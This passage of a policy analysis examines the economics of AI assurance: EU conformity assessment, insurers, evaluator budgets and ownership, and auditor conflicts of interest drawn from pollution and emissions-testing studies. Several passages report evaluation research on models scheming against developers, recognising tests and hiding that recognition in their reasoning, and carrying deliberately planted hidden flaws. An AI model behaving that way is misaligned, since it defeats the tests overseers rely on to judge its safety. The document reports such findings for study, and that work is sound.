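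Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they follow the EU's official technical standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to do these assessments. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so notified bodies have a better chance of winning this work for now. Demand should fall once the standards exist, because providers that follow them can stop paying notified bodies.

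The other route to high-risk status is through products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route only if it is a safety component of such a product, or the product itself, and product law already requires an outside assessment. The existing assessor then assesses the AI as part of the same procedure. This makes the assessment longer and probably more expensive, but most of the extra money goes to organisations that already have the client.

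The Dublin company's triage assistant probably falls under both the EU's AI law and its medical device law. The AI law lists emergency patient triage as a sensitive use but would let the company assess itself. Medical device law requires an outside assessment by a notified body for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the company would probably have needed one even without the AI law.

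Assessment firms also have to wait for the high-risk rules to take effect. The rules were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The EU's 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Big testing companies can give their staff other work, but a start-up that hired assessors for the summer of 2026 has to pay them for another sixteen months before the first rules apply.

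Notified bodies' certificates last up to four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a frontier developer can go out of date far sooner. How often assessors get repeat business will depend heavily on whether regulators count replacing an underlying model as a substantial modification.

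Where the duty applies, the provider normally picks the notified body, but a public authority does the assessment if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system. A notified body normally has to be established in the EU, so an outside firm would need a European subsidiary or an international agreement. Firms anywhere can, however, help providers with self-assessment by running tests, writing documentation and looking for gaps. This may be a larger business than notified-body work, but it is first-party work, so the provider's customers have no special reason to trust the result.

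The EU uses a different instrument for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act requires their developers to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for twenty business days, and couldn't appoint any.

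The second exception creates an opening for countries that train evaluators. A developer can more easily say that it tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator when few exist. A country that produces twenty more good teams makes that claim less believable, and so creates some of the demand for their work. The Code's criteria are competence and independence, which evaluators in London, Toronto or Singapore can meet.

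The Code is less binding than the Act but firmer than the White House accord. Companies may refuse to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026, so a signatory that ignores its commitments runs a legal risk. The developer still chooses the evaluator, and there are still few clients.

### Customers

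Large buyers can create demand for assurance even where the law doesn't require it. American companies routinely ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, other matters such as privacy. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the standards. No general law requires a SOC 2 report, but a supplier without one can lose a sale before the buyer looks at its product. When many customers ask for the same report, a supplier can pay for one and show it to all of them.

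The AICPA is now trying to extend this habit to AI. With the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, it offers SOC 2 examinations combined with certification to AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. Desai reports that the combined service includes technical tests of the agents, repeated every quarter as risks change. The quarterly tests are attractive to assessors because they bring regular work from the same client.

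A well-known name can also help with the problem of lax certificates. Few hospitals can judge a set of adversarial tests, but many purchasing departments recognise SOC 2 and have a box for it on their forms. However, a familiar name can make a narrow certificate easier to sell, because buyers may never read the report, which may cover only part of the product.

The supplier usually chooses the assessor from those the scheme accepts. Foreign specialists could win some of the technical testing, but only licensed accountants can do the SOC 2 part, and the large accounting networks already have the clients. For firms in a small country, working as subcontractors to these networks may be more realistic than competing with them.

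Banks ought to be among the best customers for assurance, because they have money and regulators hold them responsible for services they buy from others. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of AI uses came from third parties. About 46% of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, in large part because they had bought models from others.

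A bank that doesn't understand a supplier's model seems to need outside assurance, but it may not buy any. It can commission a test, ask the supplier for a certificate, or accept the supplier's own assurances, which costs least until something goes wrong. Supervisors could create demand for assurance without a new AI law by refusing to accept suppliers' unsupported statements as evidence. An overseas assessor could then sell to a British bank if the bank and its supervisor found the work credible.

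### Insurers

An insurer has more reason than most customers to distinguish strict certificates from lax ones, because it pays when a bad product causes harm. In the second row of the table, hospitals want a certificate but can't judge it. Suppose a serious failure there costs €10 million, and the yearly chance of one is 1% for a good assistant and 5% for a bad one. An insurer that recognises the strict certificate charges its holder €100,000 a year, the expected cost of claims. Holders of the lax certificate include both good and bad assistants and have an average risk of 3%, so each pays €300,000.

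After paying for insurance, the Dublin company keeps €1.10 million with the strict certificate and €1.08 million with the lax one. It therefore buys the strict certificate, even though no hospital can tell the two apart. One competent insurer has the same effect on the company's choice as six competent hospitals would.

Real insurers are not yet close to doing this. They need a record of claims to learn which assessments predict losses, and AI products change faster than such records accumulate. They also worry about many claims arriving at once, because a single flaw in a model rented by a thousand companies could harm customers of all of them. Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

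Exclusions could help assurance firms if companies respond by buying specialist cover, since a specialist insurer will want to examine the product first. AIUC's business depends on this link between a standard, audits and insurance, and so does Armilla's. Armilla, a Toronto company, began by assessing AI models and in 2025 started selling insurance against their failures, with insurers at Lloyd's of London carrying the risk.

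No law requires most AI companies to buy this cover, but a customer can insist on it in a contract. The insurer then decides which assessments it will accept, so the company is less able to shop around for an easy one. A laboratory's nationality matters less here than in the EU's system of notified bodies, because an insurer can accept a laboratory in any country if its results help to predict claims. Britain has an advantage because many of the world's specialist insurers already do business in London.

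## What evaluation firms earn and spend, and who owns them

To stay in business, an evaluation firm needs customers whose fees cover the cost of its work. Some of the best-known evaluators, however, charge no fee.

### Donations, fees, certificates and software

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It is funded almost entirely by donations, plus a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but they let it use their models extensively for free. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits.

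Transluce, a research lab that studies how models behave, is also a nonprofit. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit think tank that promotes auditing but does no audits itself. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Unlike METR, AVERI accepts gifts from non-executive employees of frontier labs.

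Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. A London nonprofit with an American donor brings foreign money into Britain and spends it on British salaries, much as an exporter would. But it can't grow by finding more customers, and it shrinks if the donor loses interest. It may also make it harder for nearby commercial firms to sell assessments, because a lab that gets a free assessment has less reason to pay for a similar one.

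Apollo Research began in London in 2023 as a nonprofit project that tests whether models scheme against their developers. By December 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that can pursue a stated mission alongside profit. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer and raised money from investors to build software for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy still supports some of the research. This suggests that even a leading evaluator that works with most of the big labs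 doesn't expect to grow on testing fees alone.

Irregular, an Israeli firm, has gone furthest as a commercial specialist. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists it under its former name, Pattern Labs, as an outside tester alongside METR and Apollo. It raised $80 million in September 2025 in a round led by the American investors Sequoia and Redpoint. Israel has no frontier lab, so Irregular is good evidence that a firm from such a country can sell to the labs, though much of the profit may go to American shareholders.

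Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, sells AI security software and runs competitions in which outsiders win prizes for breaking models. In one 2025 competition, participants made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents for about $170,000 in prizes, or less than ten cents an attack. Participants could be anywhere, which helps Gray Swan but is a drawback for a country that hopes to employ red-teamers on good salaries.

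Certifiers and accountants have a more routine and safer business. A certificate for an AI management system usually lasts three years, with annual checks, so one sale brings several years of income. Certifiers use the same standard for every client and charge mostly by the number of days an auditor works. Schellman certifies AI management systems in the US. BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells certification and also tests algorithms and datasets. The Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) together take in more than $200 billion a year, so AI assurance is a small addition to what they already sell to the same clients.

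Certification can also be slow and expensive. The UK government cites the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where the cost keeps many firms out and approval takes six months to a year on average. An AI product may change several times before it is approved.

Software sellers spend most of their money before the first sale and little on each later one, so their margins can be much higher than those of firms that sell experts' time. Software sellers also need fewer people per million pounds of sales, which means they may suit a government that wants exports better than one that wants jobs.

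### What one evaluation costs

Evaluators rarely publish contract prices, but they have published enough about their teams and budgets for a rough estimate. In November 2026, OpenAI brought in outside assessors from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of labour. AVERI's target budget works out to about $464,000 per person per year.

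Human baselines are another cost. Evaluators often need to know how well skilled people do on the same tasks, since a score of 60% means little by itself. For HCAST, a set of 189 software tasks from 2025, METR collected 563 human attempts totaling more than 1,500 hours. In a separate 2025 study, it paid experienced programmers $150 an hour.

Computing is harder to price because longer tasks cost more. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs, or less than $2 each on average.

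The table combines these figures in an imaginary contract for testing a frontier model. It isn't an estimate of what Apollo charges OpenAI.

| Item | Calculation | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | 6 people × 4 months at $464,000 a year | $929,000 | Apollo's team; AVERI's budget per person |
| Human baselines | 100 attempts × 8 hours × $150 | $120,000 | METR's hourly rate; number and length of attempts assumed |
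| Computing | 20,000 runs × $5 | $100,000 | Assumed, with longer tasks than in the 2025 runs |
| Secure facilities | Locked room, separate machines, security checks | $100,000 | Assumed |
| Total cost | | $1,249,000 | |
| Fee | | $1,500,000 | Assumed |
| Profit | | $251,000 (17% of the fee) | |

Staff make up about three-quarters of the cost. The estimate for them is the least certain of the partly published figures because it is based on the budget per person at AVERI, a think tank. That budget presumably includes rent and travel, so it overstates pay, but engineers who could work at a frontier lab may cost more than policy researchers.

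The client often covers some of the evaluator's non-staff costs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI supplies Apollo with computing and tools, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure environment at OpenAI's own site. This lowers the evaluator's costs and makes staff an even larger share of them.

A firm's costs also depend on the type of assessment it does. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, distinguishes repeating a developer's tests from reviewing its methods. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing, whereas reviewing methods mainly requires expertise and the developer's documents, so a small firm could do it with hardly any equipment.

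The table leaves out the cost of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may face liability out of proportion to their fees, and might therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems. For a firm with a profit of $251,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $250 million lawsuit would wipe out nearly all of the expected gain. Few small firms could pay such a sum, so they need insurance, a cap on liability in the contract or protection in law.

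### When the test has to be rebuilt

The profit on later contracts depends on how much of the first test the firm can use again. In the example, assume that half the staff time goes into building the test and half into running it. Building then costs about $584,000, including the human baselines, and running costs about $664,000. The margin on a repeat contract is:

margin = 1 − (running cost + share rebuilt × building cost) ÷ fee

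A client will probably expect a discount the second time, so the table also shows a fee of $1 million.

| Share of the test rebuilt | Margin at $1.5 million | Margin at $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 34% |
| Half | 36% | 4% |
| All | 17% | −25% |

At the lower fee, the firm loses money if it has to rebuild more than about 57% of the test. So the sooner tests stop being useful, the more the evaluation business resembles consultancy rather than software.

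Tests of frontier models become outdated quickly, because once models solve nearly all the tasks, the scores no longer show which model is more capable. Models may also recognise a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, tells Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found models adapt their behaviour to whoever they think is talking to them. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. An evaluator that reuses an old test may get a reassuring result only because the model recognised the test.

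Better models also make human baselines more expensive, because tasks have to be longer to challenge the models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes research on working with models that can do 200-hour tasks. At $150 an hour, 100 human attempts of 200 hours each would cost $3 million, twice the fee in the example. Evaluators can use fewer attempts or ask experts to estimate how long a task would take, but both make the comparison with people less reliable.

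Evaluation firms can reuse their infrastructure even when they have to write many new tasks. The job advertisement *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals* describes evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks for major labs and says that Apollo's internal tools have greatly sped them up. At that pace, a firm can spread the cost of its tools over perhaps 25 campaigns a year.

Another option is to assess the company instead of each model. METR did this with several developers in early 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise that METR can repeat periodically, regardless of when models are released. METR is a nonprofit, but a commercial firm could sell similar reviews by subscription.

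Application tests stay useful for longer than frontier tests. The Dublin company's evaluator needs emergency doctors to rate 2,000 patient cases. If three doctors each spend three minutes on every case, the work takes 300 hours and costs €30,000 at an assumed €100 an hour. The evaluator can reuse these ratings when the US lab updates its model, because the urgency of each case doesn't change. The test also remains useful after a perfect score, which is good news for a hospital, whereas a perfect score on a frontier test may mean that the tasks have become too easy. The evaluator does have to keep the cases secret and replace them if they leak.

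### Few clients or many

Once a frontier evaluator has spent $584,000 on building a test for one lab, it is in a weak bargaining position. If the lab then offered $700,000 for the whole contract, the evaluator would lose less by accepting (about $549,000) than by walking away ($584,000). Economists call this a hold-up problem. A firm can protect itself by charging for the building work in advance, or by selling the same test to several labs. Selling to five labs instead of one reduces the average cost per lab from $1.25 million to about $780,000.

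Gaps between contracts are just as dangerous. If the team in the example has paid work for only nine months of the year, each contract must cover a third more in staff costs, and the $251,000 profit becomes a loss of about $60,000. This is a worry when work comes in short pilots. Apollo's lasts four months, and the one described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks.

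Evaluators have some bargaining power, however, because few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The four that OpenAI chose also do different work. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developers, METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the models' internals. OpenAI therefore couldn't easily use one firm's offer to negotiate a lower price from another. If governments succeed in training many more evaluators, fees will probably fall.

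The sums can also be much larger than in the example. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. One company's share comes to $200 million a year, enough for about 430 people at AVERI's cost per head, and twenty times the $10 million a year assumed earlier for each signatory of the White House accord. The figure is expected investment, not a contract price, but it shows that a market with few clients can still be large. Smaller firms would struggle to enter at that level, since even Irregular's $80 million would cover less than five months of Accenture's share.

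Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, gives another reason to expect large firms to do well. He tells Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, and that the audit will miss any role without a counterpart. This seems right for an audit of a whole company, but it is too demanding for a narrower job, such as Transluce's review of one set of tests. Brundage and colleagues expect large firms, specialist evaluators and experts in fields such as biology to work together in mixed teams, which would leave room for a small firm that is very good at one thing.

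An application assessor's troubles start earlier, with finding customers. Imagine a firm that sells 40 tests a year at €50,000 each, for €2 million in total. If each sale takes ten days of work, including time spent on losing bids, the firm spends 400 days a year on selling, or nearly two people's working time. It is unlikely to face hold-up, though, because it doesn't depend heavily on any one client and similar clients can share the cost of a test, as thirty makers of triage assistants could by all using the Dublin patient cases.

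### What a government can make cheaper

A government that wants to help frontier evaluators can do most by lowering the cost of staff. In the example contract, cutting the annual cost per person from $464,000 to $300,000 would raise the margin from 17% to 39%, while free computing would raise it only to 23%. Subsidised computing matters more to firms that run open models on their own machines, but on these numbers it is a weak basis for a national strategy.

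Governments can't do much about pay directly. METR's founder says in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with frontier labs for staff. London is cheaper than San Francisco, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all hire there too. A country with no lab offices may have cheaper engineers, though they can still move abroad or work remotely.

Embedded evaluators work at the client's site, so a cheap location is less of an advantage. Apollo kept hiring in London but had opened a San Francisco office by May 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Our blog*. The labs could instead host some evaluators in their London offices, and asking them to would cost the British government very little.

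The British evidence on skills comes mainly from the firms themselves. The UK government says assurance providers struggle to find employees with the full range of skills they need, from machine learning to law, governance and standards. It also admits that nobody is sure which combination of skills the work requires. It has asked a consortium to draw up a skills framework and prepare for professional certification.

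The shortage is believable, but the government's roadmap gives no figures for vacancies or how long they stay open, and employers nearly always say that good people are hard to find. Pay may be part of the problem. British assurance produces about £81,000 of gross value added per job, while AVERI budgets about £350,000 per person. The two aren't directly comparable, since AVERI's figure includes things it buys from others, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many British firms aren't trying to hire the same people. A certificate for AI assurance professionals would help an ordinary firm recognise a competent auditor, but it wouldn't stop a frontier lab from doubling that auditor's salary.

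Training more evaluators increases supply, but a country that pays for the training loses some of them to the labs. Brundage and colleagues suggest training doctoral students, postdocs and professors to do some auditing alongside their academic work. These people have already passed up industry salaries, at least for now, and many countries without frontier labs have good universities.

Clusters are harder to create. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic named six evaluators between them. These were OpenAI's four, of which METR also works with Anthropic, plus Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Massachusetts (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Two of the six have London roots, counting Accenture, whose Faculty business started there and leads the work for Anthropic. The other four are American. Britain's record is good for a country without a frontier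 lab, but it probably owes a lot to DeepMind and AISI, which Canada or Singapore could not copy quickly.

### Automated testing and jobs

The UK government hopes that assurance will provide "many more jobs" than the present 12,500. If jobs grew in line with its £18.8 billion forecast, there would be about 230,000 in 2035. If AI let each worker produce five times as much, the industry would need only about 47,000 workers to reach £18.8 billion, assuming clients kept paying the same prices for work that took a fifth of the labour. But competition would push prices down, and the industry would then need many more contracts to reach the same value.

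Automation was already well under way in 2025. That October, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to try to draw out bad behaviour, and a third model scores the transcripts. Anthropic used it to test 14 models in 111 scenarios. Three months earlier, Anthropic had used AI agents to audit a model that its researchers had deliberately given a hidden flaw. A single agent found the cause in 13% of attempts, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Those agents ran on models that are now well out of date, so the figures are best read as a low starting point.

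AI has since taken over more of the skilled work. METR used to list finding new software vulnerabilities, a large part of what red-teamers sell, among the things AI would probably learn to do. It has now removed the item and explained in a footnote that AI can already do it.

People still have to check that automated tests resemble real life. Without careful guidance, Petri's scenarios often looked staged, with tools that were too convenient and results that looked fake, and a model that detects this may behave better than usual. Interviews will also be hard to automate. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and an engineer with doubts about a safety decision may not share them with a chatbot. Somebody must also sign each report and take responsibility for it, although one person could sign many.

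In a country without a frontier lab, automation also sends some of an evaluator's spending abroad. An evaluator that replaces staff with AI will often rent the best model it can find, which usually means paying one of the companies it tests. Part of the money that once paid salaries in London or Toronto then goes to companies in San Francisco. METR spends less this way because it gets free tokens, but a commercial industry can't count on its clients to provide them. Evaluators could keep more of the money at home by running open models on local computers, with some loss of quality.

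Application testing should keep more of its jobs, because it depends on local doctors, lawyers and inspectors. These professionals will need less time for each test, but a hospital may commission more tests once they are cheap. Nobody knows which effect will be larger. A government would be wise to judge its plan by income rather than the number of jobs.

### Who owns the firms

Between September 2025 and January 2026, larger foreign companies agreed to buy four European firms that test or secure AI. Of the buyers, only F5 published a price, but the press reported prices for Lakera and Faculty.

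| Firm | Home | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | Dublin | F5 (US) | 11 September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Zurich | Check Point (Israel) | 16 September 2025 | About $300 million, according to press reports |
| SplxAI | Zagreb and New York | Zscaler (US) | 3 November 2025 | Not published |
| Faculty | London | Accenture (Ireland) | 6 January 2026 | More than $1 billion, according to press reports |

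None of these firms did only evaluation. CalypsoAI, Lakera and SplxAI mainly sold security software, which a larger company can offer to thousands of existing customers as soon as it buys the firm. Faculty was mostly a consultancy that built AI systems for clients. The nationalities are also less simple than they look. Accenture is legally based in Dublin, but its shares trade in New York and Americans run much of the company. The sale of Lakera moved ownership from Switzerland to Israel, neither of which has a frontier lab.

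For labour-intensive testing, a country's income depends more on where the staff are than on the nationality of the shareholders. If a British firm had £10 million of gross value added, made up of £8 million in wages and £2 million in profit, a foreign takeover would transfer the profit to the new owner, but the wages would stay in Britain as long as the staff did. The sellers would also receive a lump sum, which those living in Britain might invest in new firms. The loss would be much bigger if the firm sold software and had £3 million in wages and £7 million in profit.

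The new owner, however, decides where to hire next. Check Point said it would build a centre for AI security around Lakera in Zurich, which is encouraging, but companies can change such plans. The new owner also gains control over the tools and data. For a government that wanted its own evaluators for reasons of security or influence, wages can't make up for losing that control.

Before its sale to Accenture, Faculty was a London firm of about 400 people, and it probably could not have promised to match Anthropic's $1 billion on its own. If its London staff do much of the work, Britain may gain more from Faculty under foreign ownership than under British ownership. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding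 Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Under that rule, Faculty could lose work because of its parent company's dealings, regardless of the quality of its own work.

Evaluation firms may also be bought by their clients. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator owned by a lab can no longer sell that lab an independent assessment, so such a purchase would take the firm out of the assurance market.

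Ownership can also move abroad without a sale. The public benefit corporation is an American type of company, so Apollo's becoming one probably gave a London organisation an American parent. Apollo's named investors include 50Y and Juniper Ventures, both from San Francisco. Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who may put the mission before other considerations. These directors could resist a sale that would harm safety, but they have no duty to keep jobs or profits in Britain.

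Some organisations are harder to buy because of their legal form. BSI operates under a Royal Charter and has no shareholders, so no company can acquire it by buying shares. A nonprofit has no shares to sell either, though it can sell its intellectual property, as Apollo's nonprofit did. Local partners own most of the Big Four's national firms and keep most of the profits, though the brand is global. These organisations are more likely to stay where they are, but they can't offer founders and early employees a stake that might be worth millions, which is one of the few ways a small firm can compete with a frontier lab for staff.

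## Conflicts of interest when the developer pays

Suppose a London firm tests the Dublin company's triage assistant and finds that it misses too many heart attacks. The firm may lose the client if it reports this plainly and will probably keep the client if it softens the report, though somebody may later discover what it left out.

Call the client's future fees V, the chance of discovery p, and the firm's loss if somebody discovers the truth L. The loss includes other clients who leave, lawsuits and perhaps a withdrawn licence. Leniency pays when

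V > pL

If V is £2 million and L is £20 million, leniency is profitable on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 10%. At 5%, the firm keeps £2 million in fees at an expected cost of £1 million.

### Few clients and many rivals

The firm in this example could have ten clients worth £2 million each, all of whom would leave after a scandal. With n such clients, L is nV and the threshold is 1/n. But a client doesn't always leave after a bad report. If it leaves with probability q, honesty costs the firm only qV on average, and the threshold falls to q/n.

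| Equal clients | Threshold if a strict report always loses the client | Threshold if it loses the client one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.25% |

A frontier evaluator with five clients has much more reason to be lenient than an application assessor with a hundred, because each client provides a larger share of its revenue. Competition adds to the temptation, since an unhappy client is more likely to leave if it can hire another evaluator. A government that trains many more evaluators makes it easier for a developer to replace one that reports unfavorable results.

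The bottom row of the table is too optimistic about large firms. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, out of about $9 billion in worldwide revenue. By the table's arithmetic, Andersen should have been strict unless the chance of discovery was well under 1%. It approved Enron's misleading accounts anyway and collapsed in 2002. Enron was a small client for Andersen as a whole but a huge one for the Houston office and the partner in charge. V should therefore measure the client's value to the people who decide what goes in the report.

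Nobody has measured p for AI assessors, and it must vary a lot with the claim. Anyone with an account can test a released model and contradict an overly favourable report about its behaviour, but only insiders can tell whether a developer's internal monitoring works as the auditor says. Developers also replace their models so often that, by the time something goes wrong, it may be hard to prove that an earlier report was false when the auditor signed it.

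### Leniency without lying

An assessor seldom needs to falsify results to favor the developer paying it. The London firm could test the assistant only on tidy messages in standard English, get excellent results and report them accurately. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings like these for an endorsement of the whole system.

The assessor may also have helped to design the controls it is judging, so it would have to criticise its own work to report problems with them. Consulting also increases V. More than half of Andersen's fees from Enron were for work other than the audit, so a strict audit put that income at risk as well as the audit fees.

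The developer paying for an evaluation may control what the public sees of it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators almost always negotiate confidential contracts case by case, and public reports often omit details of method that outsiders would need to check the findings. An evaluator could write a highly critical report that only the developer reads. METR partly addressed this problem by reviewing an unredacted safety document and then saying publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

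The hope of future work can influence an evaluator in the same way as a threat. An evaluator offered a short pilot will be thinking about the longer contract that might follow, and its staff may be thinking about jobs at the lab. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

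### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives makes them more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The system had good safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could remove those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

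The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
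- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but backchecks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

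The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

In the formula, random assignment and central payment removed most of V, because a plant could no longer reward a friendly auditor, and backchecks raised p. The researchers tested these changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if backcheckers began to collude with auditors. The results persuaded the regulator to require random assignment in 2015, according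 to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted fees set in advance.

Much of this should carry over to application assurance. A second laboratory could rerun the Dublin company's 2,000 patient cases on the same version of the assistant. That is easier than repeating a measurement at a chimney, where emissions change from day to day.

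The Gujarat audit scheme carries over less well to frontier models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing similar work in the first year of the experiment, whereas the few leading AI evaluators specialise in different risks. Two honest teams can also reach different results because one is better at drawing out what a model can do. A bonus for agreeing with the backcheck would then penalise a team that found a flaw the backcheck missed. An AI evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer works, while a pollution auditor spent about a day at the plant on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

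Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant's electricity to be cut off. Honest reports on AI will have less effect if nobody has similar power over developers.

### Emissions tests in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examine a market in which customers choose their inspector. They analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete for drivers on price, but they could attract them by passing their cars.

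Most testing stations also repaired cars. Owners of one common model spent over $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, about half of which was gross profit for the garage. Failing that car on a $27 test could therefore put about $1,100 a year in gross profit at risk. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each competitor led the station to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. New stations responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't respond at all.

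The study isn't an experiment, and areas with many garages differ from areas with few. But the effect was concentrated in older cars, for which the rules made cheating easier, and this is hard to explain by honest differences between areas. Stations were also unlikely to be punished. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, so fewer than 2% of stations lost their licence, even temporarily.

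Consultancies that sell AI assurance alongside larger services are in much the same position as these garages. The finding about new stations is a particular problem for a country that plans to build its industry from start-ups. AI assessors can also compete on price, which may make the problem worse because a lenient assessment takes less work and so costs less to provide.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports evidence that competition deters corporate misconduct. Firms did worse in their markets after misbehaving, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition.

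The two findings are compatible. Customers who are hurt by misconduct punish it by leaving if they have an alternative, but a driver with a dirty car benefits from a lenient test. A developer that pays for a lenient report benefits in the same way, while a hospital that relies on the report bears the risk, as people who breathe the exhaust do. If hospitals chose and paid the assessors, more competition would probably make the assessors stricter.

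Specialisation may also help. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that a market with many small firms isn't vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches. An evaluator known for one difficult kind of test is harder to replace, which lowers q.

### Credit ratings and breast implants

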